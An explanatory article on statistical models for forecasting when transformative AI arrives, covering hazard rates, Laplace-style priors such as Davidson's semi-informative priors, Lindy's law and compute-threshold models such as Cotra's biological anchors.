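# Hazard-rate and cumulative-progress models of when transformative AI arrives

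## What the forecasts date, and the mathematics of waiting times

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on the world are comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Forecasts of its arrival differ by decades, partly because forecasters disagree about whether the arrival is more like an earthquake or a reservoir overflowing. In the simplest model of earthquakes, one is equally likely to strike in any year, so a quiet decade gives no hint of when the next will come. A reservoir overflows once enough water has run in, so anyone who knows the inflow and the height of the dam can work out the day.

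Some forecasters use hazard-rate models, in which transformative AI arrives by chance, with some probability each year. Others use cumulative-progress models, in which it arrives when computing power, research or capability crosses a required level. A third group counts the ideas that are still missing, using models that combine features of both.

### Which event?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, traces the term "transformative AI" to Holden Karnofsky, who used it in 2016 for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often use a measurable version, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord sets the threshold at AI that could take over the world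 if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability, as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* (2026) that a system that was superb at scientific research but poor at most other jobs could be transformative without being general. A system could also be general without yet being transformative, because effects take time. Sarma and colleagues separate the date on which a capability first exists, the date on which people use it widely, and the date on which it measurably changes society. American factories took two to four decades after they first adopted electricity to show productivity gains across the sector. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, so past lags may be a poor guide to AI.

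The choice of event can change a forecast more than any evidence does. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues note that the wording of the question accounts for some of this 69-year gap.

A further difficulty with AGI is that some people think it has already arrived. Musser recalls in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced in 2023 that it had arrived. In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors argued in a comment in *Nature* that current large language models, the systems behind chatbots, qualify. According to Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, they ranked the evidence in three tiers: ordinary conversation, expert performance in several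 fields, and revolutionary discoveries. They found that the best models met the first two standards, and argued that few humans meet the third.

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a press report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker NVIDIA, said the same month that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

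Plenty of people disagree. In early 2026, before Astra, Todd checked four prominent definitions and found that the systems of the time met none of them. OpenAI's definition, for instance, requires AI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story objected that Chen and his co-authors, writing in *Nature*, start from "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" and later dismiss the tasks that need a body. Ord would set the bar somewhat higher than Chen and his co-authors do, but he agrees that the matter is already debatable.

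All this is awkward for an event model, which needs an event that can be dated. The *Nature* paper itself, as quoted by Daily Nous, says that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary". In the Forethought essay, Ord compares the problem to hikers seeing a mountain rise into cloud. From the valley, "inside the cloud" is a useful description, but on the slope the mist thickens gradually and nobody can name the step at which they entered it. A few years of vagueness hardly matters to a forecast with a median forty years away, but it overwhelms one with a median three years away.

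One remedy is a sharp criterion. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, for example, proposed ten tasks and would count success at eight as strong evidence of generality. That success would have a clear date, though perhaps not one anyone cares about. Even on a sharp test, the result can depend on the software used. AGI Society records that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with the standard test software, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Ord's remedy is to date the effects instead, which seems better for most purposes. The announcements of 2023 and 2026 concern what models can do, and none amounts to a claim that a change on the scale of the industrial revolution has already happened.

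### Survival functions and hazard rates

Statisticians have standard tools for modeling the time until an event, which they developed to study deaths and machine failures. Let T be the unknown waiting time until transformative AI arrives. The survival function S(t) is the probability that transformative AI has not arrived by time t, so it starts at 1 and never increases.

The hazard rate h(t) is the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast to develop AI, has the same definition for the risk of losing control of an AI system. The condition "given that it has not happened yet" does most of the work. Over a short interval dt, a share h(t)·dt of the remaining probability disappears:

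dS = −h(t) · S(t) · dt

The solution is

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

The integral of the hazard rate over time is the cumulative hazard, usually written H. The probability that the event has happened is 1 − e^(−H), which is close to H when H is small. For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of 11.3%.

In a hazard-rate model, the event is certain to happen eventually only if the cumulative hazard grows without limit, a condition that *Modifying Survival Models To Accommodate Thresholding Behavior* (2022) states. If research stalled and the hazard fell so fast that the cumulative hazard levelled off at 2, the chance that transformative AI never arrived would be e^(−2), or about 14%.

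In the simplest case, the hazard rate is constant, say 3% a year. After ten years the cumulative hazard is 0.3, so the chance of arrival within ten years is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26%. The median arrival time, when S(t) falls to one half, is ln 2 / 0.03, or about 23 years. The mean is longer, 1/0.03 or about 33 years, because the distribution has a long tail. Even if a forecaster is certain of the rate, the date remains very uncertain, with a 10% chance of arrival within three and a half years and a 10% chance of a wait of more than 77.

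A constant rate also makes the process memoryless, which means that past effort without success does not change the chance of success now. If the median wait is 23 years at the start and 23 years pass without success, the median remaining wait is still 23 years. This holds only if the forecaster knows the rate. If the rate is uncertain, as *Survival Times and Probabilities* assumes for the closure of a web service, a long wait is evidence that the rate is low, so the forecaster should expect a longer remaining wait even though the process is memoryless.

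### Arrival in several steps

Suppose now that transformative AI needs several advances, one after another, and that each takes a random, memoryless time. The total wait then follows an Erlang distribution, which telephone engineers first used for queues of calls. With k steps, each at rate λ, the survival function is the probability that fewer than k steps are complete:

S(t) = e^(−λt) · [1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + … + (λt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

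Four successive steps at 12% a year each make a fair comparison with the constant rate of 3%, because the average wait is again 33 years.

| Years from now | One step: hazard per year | One step: chance of arrival so far | Four steps: hazard per year | Four steps: chance of arrival so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 0.003% | under 0.001% |
| 10 | 3% | 26% | 1.1% | 3% |
| 20 | 3% | 45% | 3.2% | 22% |
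| 40 | 3% | 70% | 6.2% | 71% |

With four steps, the hazard starts at zero because all four advances are extremely unlikely to happen almost at once. It then climbs towards 12% as it becomes more likely that only one step remains. The two forecasts give the same average wait and almost the same chance of arrival within forty years, but their chances of arrival within the next ten years differ by a factor of nearly eight.

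Those hazards are for an observer who cannot tell how many steps are complete. Someone who knew the number would see no immediate chance of arrival until three advances had been made, and a 12% chance a year from then on. For that person, years without an advance would not shorten the expected wait.

The number of steps also determines how wide the forecast is. For an Erlang wait with k steps, the standard deviation as a share of the mean is 1/√k, which is 100% for one step, 50% for four and 10% for a hundred. With enough small random steps, the randomness averages out, so a process made entirely of chance events can look like a reservoir filling steadily.

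### One formula for both pictures

A cumulative-progress model also implies a hazard rate. Let x(t) be the progress made by time t, on any scale that only goes up, such as the logarithm of the computing power used to train the largest model. Let g = dx/dt be the speed of progress. Transformative AI arrives when x reaches an unknown threshold. The forecaster's beliefs about the threshold have density f and distribution function F, so F(x) is the probability that the threshold is at or below x.

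AI has not yet arrived at time t if the threshold is still ahead, so S(t) = 1 − F(x(t)). The hazard rate is the rate at which S falls, divided by S. The chain rule gives

h(t) = g · f(x) / (1 − F(x))

The hazard is the amount of progress made per year times the probability that the threshold lies within each unit of that progress, given that it was not in the range already covered. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from zero to ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above today's training compute, and compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year. The hazard starts at 5% a year. After ten years without success, half the range has been ruled out and the hazard is 10%. After eighteen years, it is 50%.

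If the forecaster knows the threshold exactly, the hazard is zero until progress reaches it, and the event is then certain, as with the reservoir whose dam has been measured. At the other extreme, f(x)/(1 − F(x)) may be constant, say 6% per order of magnitude. If progress is half an order of magnitude a year, the hazard is a constant 3% a year, which gives the same curve as before. Earthquakes are a bit like this. Strain builds up along a fault until the rock gives way, and the date looks random largely because nobody can measure how much strain the rock will bear.

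Every forecast that spreads its probability smoothly over future dates has a hazard rate, even if the forecaster never mentions one. In different models, the rate may depend on time alone, on inputs, or on how many steps are complete. It depends on inputs in models that project training compute and in economists' models of research races, where more spending raises the chance of discovery. Some approaches mix these, and Tom Davidson's priors, for instance, can count either calendar years or units of research effort as the trials.

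A published curve of dates cannot show which of these is right. Suppose two forecasters both give a 3% chance of arrival each year, but she thinks the chance depends on the passage of time and he thinks it depends on growth in compute. They agree about every date as long as compute keeps growing at its present rate. If that growth stops for five years, she still gives a 14% chance of arrival in that time, while he gives zero, because g is zero.

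### Unpredictable dates and abrupt changes

People often confuse whether anyone can predict when transformative AI will arrive with whether capability will jump when it does. Comparing its arrival to an earthquake adds to the confusion, because earthquakes are both unpredictable and sudden.

How predictable the arrival date is and how large the jump in capability is are separate questions. If capability rises by 1% a month and nobody knows the level at which AI becomes transformative, the date is hard to predict, but the model that reaches that level is only 1% better than the one before it. If a laboratory instead sets a public date for switching on a far more capable model, everyone knows the date in advance, but the jump is still large.

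Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, analyse a case where the change is as abrupt as mathematics allows and the date may or may not be predictable. They assume that better AI speeds up AI research. Improvements arrive after random, memoryless waits, each multiplies the quality of the software, and each shortens the expected wait for the next. If this feedback is strong enough, progress runs off to infinity in a finite time. (In practice that marks the point where the equations stop applying.)

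The smooth version of the same law has no randomness, so it gives a single date. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this general kind to world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

In the random version, the spread of dates depends on the size of the steps. With Li and colleagues' illustrative growth rates, their formulas give an average wait of about 17 months and a standard deviation of less than one month if each idea improves the software by 1%. If each idea is a tenfold improvement, the average is 25 months and the standard deviation is 16 months. The explosion at the end is equally abrupt in both cases, so its abruptness does not determine how predictable its date is. These figures are not forecasts, since nobody has established that AI research feeds back on itself this strongly.

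Li and colleagues also prove that, in their model, the forecast's relative error does not shrink as the event gets closer. If each idea doubles the quality of the software, the wait from the start is about 19 months, give or take 7. When the expected wait has fallen to three months, the margin is still about a third of that.

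## Arrival as a chance event

Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecasts AGI from little more than how long researchers have been trying to build it and the fact that they have not yet succeeded. A forecaster can know both without knowing how AI works. Davidson asks the reader to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learns once a year how much effort and computing power the world has put into AI, and that there is still no AGI. He then asks what probability she should give in 2021 to AGI by the end of 2036. To the usual definition of AGI, he adds the condition that it must do the work at no greater cost than a human would charge.

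Leaving out so much evidence gives people who disagree about AI progress a common starting point. More detailed forecasts depend on judgements they dispute, such as how far the field has come or which steps remain, but they can agree on how long the effort has lasted. They can then see how strong their other evidence must be to justify their own forecasts. Someone who moves from a 5% probability of AGI by 2036 to 60%, for example, needs evidence that is almost thirty times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it is not.

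The method also puts a number on a popular argument, that researchers have failed for so long that they are unlikely to succeed soon.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all she knows is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p. Before the first trial, he assumed, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Each observation then shifts belief towards the values of p that fit it best. For an event that has failed to happen in n trials, the chance that it happens in the next one comes out as

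1 / (n + 2)

The same answer comes from adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and taking the share of successes.

By the usual account, AI research began at a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956. Davidson counts 64 failed years up to 2020, so Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/66, or 1.5%, for 2021. Each further failure lowers the figure slightly. The chance of failing in all sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 is

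65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

which leaves a chance of about 20% that AGI arrives by the end of 2036.

Davidson rejects Laplace's rule of succession because it is too optimistic about early success. Applied in 1956, with no years of failure yet observed (n = 0), the rule gives a 50% probability of AGI within a year and 91% within ten years. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year, and people knew that in 1956. This excess optimism still affects the forecast in 2020, since starting from a more sensible first-year probability gives a lower probability of AGI by 2036.

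The record counts against the rule too. It gave AGI a 98% chance of arriving by 2020.

A second fault is that the answer depends on the length of a trial, and nothing about AI research makes a year the right length. With one-year trials, the chance of AGI in the first decade is 91%. It falls to 83% with two-year trials and rises to 99% with one-month trials.

### Davidson's four inputs

Laplace's rule contains four hidden choices, and Davidson turns each of them into an input that the forecaster sets.

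- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first trial, before anyone has seen a failure. Laplace's value is 1/2.
- The number of virtual successes controls how firmly the forecaster holds that first opinion. Laplace's value is 1.
- The regime start-time is the date from which failures count as evidence.
- The trial definition fixes what counts as one attempt, such as a calendar year.

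Write the first-trial probability as 1/N and the number of virtual successes as v. The forecaster behaves as if she had already seen v successes in vN trials. After n real failures, the share of successes is v/(vN + n), so the chance of success on the next trial is

1 / (N + n/v)

With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/300, this becomes 1/(300 + n), or 1/364 after 64 failures. The probabilities of failure in each of the next sixteen years multiply to 363/379, which leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036, about a fifth of what Laplace's rule gives.

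The number of virtual successes is the least intuitive input. If a forecaster starts with a 1/100 annual chance of success and then sees fifty years of failure, her estimate falls to 1/600 with a tenth of a virtual success, 1/150 with one, and 1/105 with ten. The fall to 1/600 seems too steep, because fifty failures should hardly surprise someone who expected a 1/100 chance each year. Davidson finds values between a half and one the most reasonable. The choice within that range makes little difference here, since using a half instead of one lowers the probability of arrival by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%. As the number grows without limit, the forecaster stops learning from failure, and the model becomes a constant, memoryless hazard, as if she already knew the rate.

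The start date looks like a more serious weakness. Davidson uses 1956, but one could count from the first digital computer in 1945, or from about 2000, when a billion dollars first bought roughly as much computing power as a human brain may have. One could also argue that people have tried to automate their work since ancient times. He works out the chance of AGI by 2036 for several combinations:

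| First-trial probability | Counting from 2000 | From 1956 | From 1650 | From 5000 BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% | 0.23% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.20% |

At 1/300, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 hardly matters, because a forecaster who expected a long wait learns little from 44 extra years of failure. Only the ancient start date has a drastic effect, because it counts a Bronze Age year the same as a twentieth-century year. When Davidson weights each year by its technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 amount to about 139 modern years. The drastic effect in the bottom-right corner of the table then disappears, and the estimate at 1/300 is 3.1%.

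The table also shows how much the long record of failure should change a forecast. A forecaster who thought AGI was easy has to lower their estimate a lot. Even with Laplace's 50% chance in the first year, 64 years of failure from 1956 leave only a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. A forecaster who gave the first year a 1/1000 chance moves only to 1/1064. Failure so far is therefore a good reason to doubt that AGI is imminent but a poor reason to think it is centuries away. Anyone who gives it a 1% chance by 2036 on these grounds must have believed from the start that it would probably take many centuries.

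### Where 1 in 300 comes from

The forecast now depends almost entirely on the first-trial probability. A forecaster can set it by judging the chance of success over a longer period, even though nobody could have built AGI in 1957 and no historical record gives the odds. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/N is equivalent to an even chance of success within N − 1 trials, so 1/300 means an even chance by 2255, 299 years after 1956. It also means a 25% chance within the first century of effort, and people can have reasonable opinions about what a research field achieves in a century.

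Davidson forms his opinion from four reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble AGI in some respect.

The one he finds most relevant is ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists eleven successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. On its own, that would suggest a first-trial probability of about 1/76, but the list leaves out projects that failed. He allows for this and settles on 1/300 as a conservative estimate and 1/50 as an optimistic one.

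We can check whether a first-trial probability is too high by applying the same reasoning to other technologies that scientists are trying to build. Suppose they were pursuing ten transformative technologies in 2020. If each had a high chance of success, we should expect several to succeed within a decade, but Davidson expects fewer than 0.5. This suggests that the first-trial probability should be at most 1/100. Similarly, if history contains two transformative changes in work and society, and such changes are more likely when technology advances faster, the probability should be below 1/130.

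His best data, which are also his least relevant, come from the research group AI Impacts. It found that a notable unsolved conjecture in mathematics had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of research.

Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak. He favours a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 and says that one could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. With calendar years as trials and 1956 as the start, that range gives a probability of between 1.5% and 9% by 2036. The estimate is still debatable, but it improves on Laplace's 50%, which was arbitrary and absurd, because critics can now dispute the reasoning behind it, such as the list of eleven technologies.

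### Researchers and computing power as trials

A calendar year is a poor measure of effort because the field grew from a few dozen people in 1956 to many thousands by 2020. With so few people, a year of work in 1956 surely gave less chance of success than one in 2020.

The obvious correction is to count each researcher-year as one trial. Davidson decides against it, because with a growing field it concentrates the probability around one particular period. It also leaves the forecaster just as optimistic after a thousand years of failure by an ever larger field. His preferred trial is a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far, and he derives it from a standard economic model of research:

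dA/dt = δ · L · A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the productivity of new research, and evidence from many fields suggests it is below 1. Solving the equation makes A proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)), where R is the total number of researcher-years. Each 1% increase in R therefore raises A by a fixed percentage. If every 1% increase in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, then every 1% increase in R also has a constant chance of producing it.

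Davidson uses the growth rate of a typical field to set the first-trial probability. The effective number of researchers in the United States grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. For AI he uses about 11%, based on the growth in peer-reviewed papers, though other sources range from 3% to 21%. At those rates, each calendar year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field. The 64 years to 2020 then count as about 159 typical years, and the next sixteen as about 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%. Faster growth increases both the number of trials that have already failed and the number in the next sixteen years, but the second effect is larger, so the probability rises.

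For computing power, a trial is a 1% increase in the compute used to develop the largest AI system to date. Davidson starts counting from the amount of compute one dollar bought in 1956. By 2020 the price of compute had fallen by eleven orders of magnitude, and OpenAI had spent around $4.6 million training GPT-3, which adds almost seven more. He expects falling prices to add another two by 2036, and alternately assumes a largest training budget of $100 million or $100 billion.

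He still has to convert compute into an equivalent amount of research. Better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, by a factor of 44 in seven years, while total AI research roughly doubled. One doubling of research therefore had the same effect as five or six doublings of compute, and he uses five. At that rate, a tenfold increase in compute is equivalent to about eleven typical years of research. With the first-trial probability still at 1/300 per typical year, he gets a 7% probability of arrival by 2036 on the smaller budget and 13% on the larger.

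His central figure for compute, 15%, is higher because he averages this method with three others that draw on estimates of the computation in human brains and in evolution. One of those three spreads probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between two biological estimates, 10^21 and 10^41 operations, and reserves some for a higher requirement. By itself, it gives 22%.

By this point the chance model has nearly become a threshold model. In the formula h = g · f(x)/(1 − F(x)), let x be the number of orders of magnitude by which compute has grown since 1956, and g the growth per year. Davidson's compute trials, with the exchange rate above, amount to

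h = g / (27 + x)

A forecaster would use this if she believed that AGI requires a fixed but unknown amount of compute, with a 50% chance, as of 1956, that the amount is below about 10^33 operations. (GPT-3 used 3 × 10^23.) She would not need to think of arrival as a yearly lottery, because her forecast depends on budgets and chip prices.

The full set of results for AGI by 2036 shows how much depends on the unit:

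| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

(The central and high figures for compute already give half their weight to a late start.)

To combine them, Davidson starts with a weight of 30% on each kind of trial and 10% on AGI being impossible. He then shifts weight away from the versions that assigned the highest probability to AGI by 2020. The result is a central estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. More sceptical inputs throughout give 1%, and more generous ones 18%. For 2100, the central estimate is 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%, so the median arrival date is after 2100. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to Davidson's work by the AI research group Epoch AI,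 also gives about 6% by 2030 and 11% by 2050.

### Are they really trials?

A common objection to modelling invention as a yearly coin toss is that the chance of success changes over time. No number of attempts in ancient Greece would have produced an electric light bulb. The chance was zero until chemistry, glassmaking and the supply of electricity had advanced far enough, and then it rose quickly. Attempts at AGI also build on one another, so a constant chance per trial looks plainly false. The objection is weaker for the last stretch of a long effort. Once the prerequisites were in place, Thomas Edison's laboratory did test one filament material after another, much as Davidson's model assumes, but the model is meant to cover the whole effort.

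Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic but argues in his Appendix 12 that his results do not depend on it. One can treat the model as a probability distribution over the total effort that AGI requires, which a forecaster can accept whether or not research works like a series of random trials. With one virtual success, the probability that AGI takes exactly n units of effort is roughly N/(N + n)².

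He thinks another reasonable curve would rarely change the answer by more than a factor of two. If the chance per year stays at 1/300 instead of falling, the figure for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.2%. The gap is wider for more optimistic inputs. At 1/100, a constant chance gives 15%, compared with 8.9% in his model. Requiring several goals instead of one also changes the answer by less than a factor of two, provided that the chance of success in the first century stays the same.

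This answers part of the complaint, because the shape of the curve does matter less than the first-trial probability, which varies by a factor of ten within Davidson's preferred range. But his comparisons hold fixed the beliefs that a critic would want to change. Someone who thinks the prerequisites for AGI fell into place around 2020 expects the hazard to rise sharply at about that time. Davidson excludes such a curve because the woman in isolation has no grounds for favoring one period over another. He is right about her, but a critic who has not been isolated may have such grounds. Davidson himself says the argument is not watertight.

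### A rule without a unit of time

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) fixes only the rule's dependence on the unit of time. In its example, seismologists have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. Laplace's rule gives a 1/3 chance of an earthquake in the next decade if they treat the past decade as a single trial, but 10/21, or 48%, if they treat it as ten one-year trials.

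The remedy is to keep cutting. Suppose an event has not happened in n years, and divide those years into K equal slices, each a failed trial. The next m years contain K·m/n slices of the same length. By Laplace's rule, the chance that all of them fail is

(K + 1) / (K + 1 + K·m/n)

As the slices become infinitely thin, this approaches n/(n + m). The chance that the event happens within the next m years is therefore

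m / (m + n)

The seismologists should settle on 1/2.

If AGI has not yet arrived, n is 70 in 2026. The rule then gives a 1/71, or 1.4%, chance that AGI arrives in the next year, 12.5% in the next ten years and 26% by 2050. The cumulative probability reaches 50% in 2096.

Davidson's model with calendar years uses almost the same formula, m/(m + n + 299), with 299 added to the denominator. His first-trial probability has the same effect as adding 299 years of failure before 1956. This prior alone lowers the chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026 from 12.5% to 2.6%. It also makes his estimate less sensitive than the simpler rule to the choice of start date. The simpler rule gives 28% for the same ten years if the clock starts in 2000 and 2.6% if it starts in 1650. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule is a poor guide when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is still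 short. They consider Davidson's approach a solid choice where reference classes exist.

The same formula can be derived without reference to trials. The astrophysicist Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. As *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* recounts, he reasoned that nothing was special about the timing of his visit, so it was equally likely to fall at any point in the Wall's lifetime. There was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half, in which case the Wall would last for another one-third to three times its current age. That gave a range of 2⅔ to 24 years, and the Wall came down 20 years after his visit.

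Something that has lasted n years will last more than m more years only if the present falls within the first n/(n + m) of its lifetime. If the present is equally likely to fall at any point in that lifetime, the probability is n/(n + m), as in Sevilla and Erdil's rule. Gott usually quoted a 95% range for the remaining lifetime, from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it. For the 70 years without AGI, that range is about 1.8 to 2,730 more years.

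One correct prediction at even odds proves little. The sequel, *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), argues that assuming we observe something at an ordinary moment does not justify predicting how long it will last from its known age. Before learning the Wall's age, a random visitor can say that she has an even chance of arriving in the middle half of its life. Once she knows the age, she also needs a view about how long such things last. The formula follows if she considered every order of magnitude of total lifetime equally likely beforehand, but otherwise it generally fails. In Davidson's example, we don't expect a building that has stood for a month to come down in another month, because most buildings last longer than that.

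A further problem with AGI is that many people are asking in 2026 when it will arrive because AI has recently become much more capable. 2026 is therefore a special year, not one picked at random.

Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something about which nothing else is known will last about as long again as it has lasted so far, belongs to the same family. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long signals from alien technology might persist, derives the mathematics from the assumption that the average remaining lifetime is a fixed multiple, a, of the present age. With S(n) for the probability of surviving to age n, the assumption is

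∫ₙ^∞ S(t) dt = a · n · S(n)

Differentiating both sides with respect to n and rearranging gives

S′(n)/S(n) = −(1 + 1/a)/n

so S(n) falls in proportion to n^(−(1 + 1/a)). Statisticians call this a power law or a Pareto distribution. The hazard rate is (1 + 1/a)/n, which halves each time the age doubles.

"About as long again" is too ambiguous to be much help in planning for the next decade, because it could describe either the average or the median remaining wait. If the average remaining wait equals the age, then a = 1, the exponent is 2, and the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 1 − (70/80)², or 23%. If the median remaining wait equals the age, the exponent is 1 and the chance is 12.5%, as in Sevilla and Erdil's rule, where the average wait is infinite. The exponent equals the number of virtual successes, so half a virtual success gives a 6% chance.

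### What the prior leaves out

Davidson offers his 8% as a prior for people to update with the evidence he deliberately excluded, including what AI systems could do, how fast they were improving and what AI researchers expected. He published it in March 2021, using evidence up to 2020. Even then, he thought his figures for the next few years were too high because the systems of the time were so far from AGI. Assuming no AGI by 2025 cuts his central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%, largely because fewer years remain. He noted that surveys of experts gave higher probabilities than his own for later decades.

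The prior therefore leaves out the chatbots that followed GPT-3, as well as GPT-6 Astra. A year in which AI barely improved and a year in which it learned to do a large share of office work each count as one failed trial if neither ended with AGI. By 2026, this excludes a lot of evidence. The only fact about results that the model uses is that nobody has built AGI yet, and even that is now disputed.

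An earlier paper, *Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013), anticipated this difficulty. It also uses a Pareto distribution, but for the date on which researchers will see a clear path to AGI, which it compares to an aircraft starting to taxi towards the runway. After that date, a forecaster can estimate the remaining distance and the speed, and has little reason to go on counting years. Davidson concedes the same about his own model. The number of transistors on a chip, for example, has grown at a fairly steady rate, so forecasters extend that trend rather than count the years in which engineers have failed to reach some number.

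## Arrival as a threshold reached by growing inputs

Cumulative-progress models are based on the observation that AI systems have improved as developers put more computing power and research into them. Computing power is fairly easy to measure, and part of its future growth is visible in advance because data centres and chip factories take years to build. Carl Shulman also starts from the link between inputs and improvement when he argues that the inputs cannot keep growing this fast for long.

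Nobody has observed the level that transformative AI requires, so forecasters have based their estimates of it on the human brain, evolution and, more recently, the length of the tasks that AI can do.

### Brains as a yardstick

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good wrote that people would probably build an "ultraintelligent machine" within the twentieth century. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec based a forecast on computing power. He estimated how much computation it takes to match the human retina, scaled that up to the whole brain, and got about 10^13 operations a second. He then extended the trend in the price of computing and expected machines as capable as people by 2010.

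The hardware came early. Japan's Earth Simulator, the fastest supercomputer of 2002, performed more than 3 × 10^13 operations a second, but nobody knew how to make it intelligent. By then, Moravec had moved his predicted date to 2040. His estimate covered the computing power needed to run a mind, but not the search for the right program.

Developers now carry out that search by training neural networks, so Ajeya Cotra's report on "biological anchors" (2020), written at Open Philanthropy, estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative one. Biology provides two rough comparisons. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, a person has used about 10^24 by the age of 32. The evolution of that brain took far more, perhaps 10^41 operations if one counts the nervous systems of all our ancestors.

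Most of Cotra's other estimates lie between these two. They assume a network about as large as a brain, or one with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, and estimate how much training it would need from how machine learning systems have behaved so far. The amount depends heavily on what Cotra calls the effective horizon, which is how long the network must run before its performance can be judged. Training takes much less computation when feedback comes every second than when it takes months.

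She gave 65% of her weight to the brain-sized networks, 5% to a human lifetime, 10% each to the genome and evolution, and the last 10% to the possibility that none of these is enough. According to Epoch AI, the full range runs from 10^24 to 10^52 operations.

She then projected when somebody could afford the training. Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, and the price of computation would halve every two and a half. The largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of American GDP. Over a decade, algorithms and prices would each narrow the gap between affordable and required computation by a factor of about 16, and spending would narrow it by a factor of 32, for a combined factor of about 8,000.

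Epoch AI puts the resulting probability of transformative AI at 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. The forecast is wide mostly because of the anchors. At four orders of magnitude a decade, crossing the range from 10^24 to 10^52 would take 70 years.

### Research that speeds up research

In Cotra's model, algorithms improve at the same rate whether or not AI helps to improve them. Davidson's 2023 takeoff model drops this assumption. He kept her method for setting the requirement, with a central estimate of 10^36 operations using 2020 algorithms, but added that AI able to do a fifth of human cognitive work might need only 10^32. Between those levels, AI takes over a growing share of the tasks in designing chips and algorithms. People can then concentrate on the remaining tasks, so research speeds up, and getting from the lower level to the higher one takes less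 time than the earlier trend would suggest.

GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, extends the loop to the whole economy. Automation raises output, higher output pays for more investment in computing, and more computing allows further automation.

With Davidson's own settings, the takeoff model gave AGI in 2040. Some summaries give 2043, but in Epoch AI's review, that is the median of Samotsvety, a team of forecasters. Davidson's earlier trial-counting prior had put the median after 2100, so counting inputs and including feedback on their growth brought his forecast forward by at least sixty years. GATE gives 2034 with its median settings.

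Good's forecast and Moravec's 1988 forecast were too early, while the models of the 2020s now look too late. In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to 2040, partly because she had lowered her estimate of what would count as transformative. Davidson's model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s when run with newer figures for compute and algorithms. The largest error was in the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra's rate amounts to about a fivefold improvement in six years, and some modellers in 2026 assume a fivefold improvement in one.

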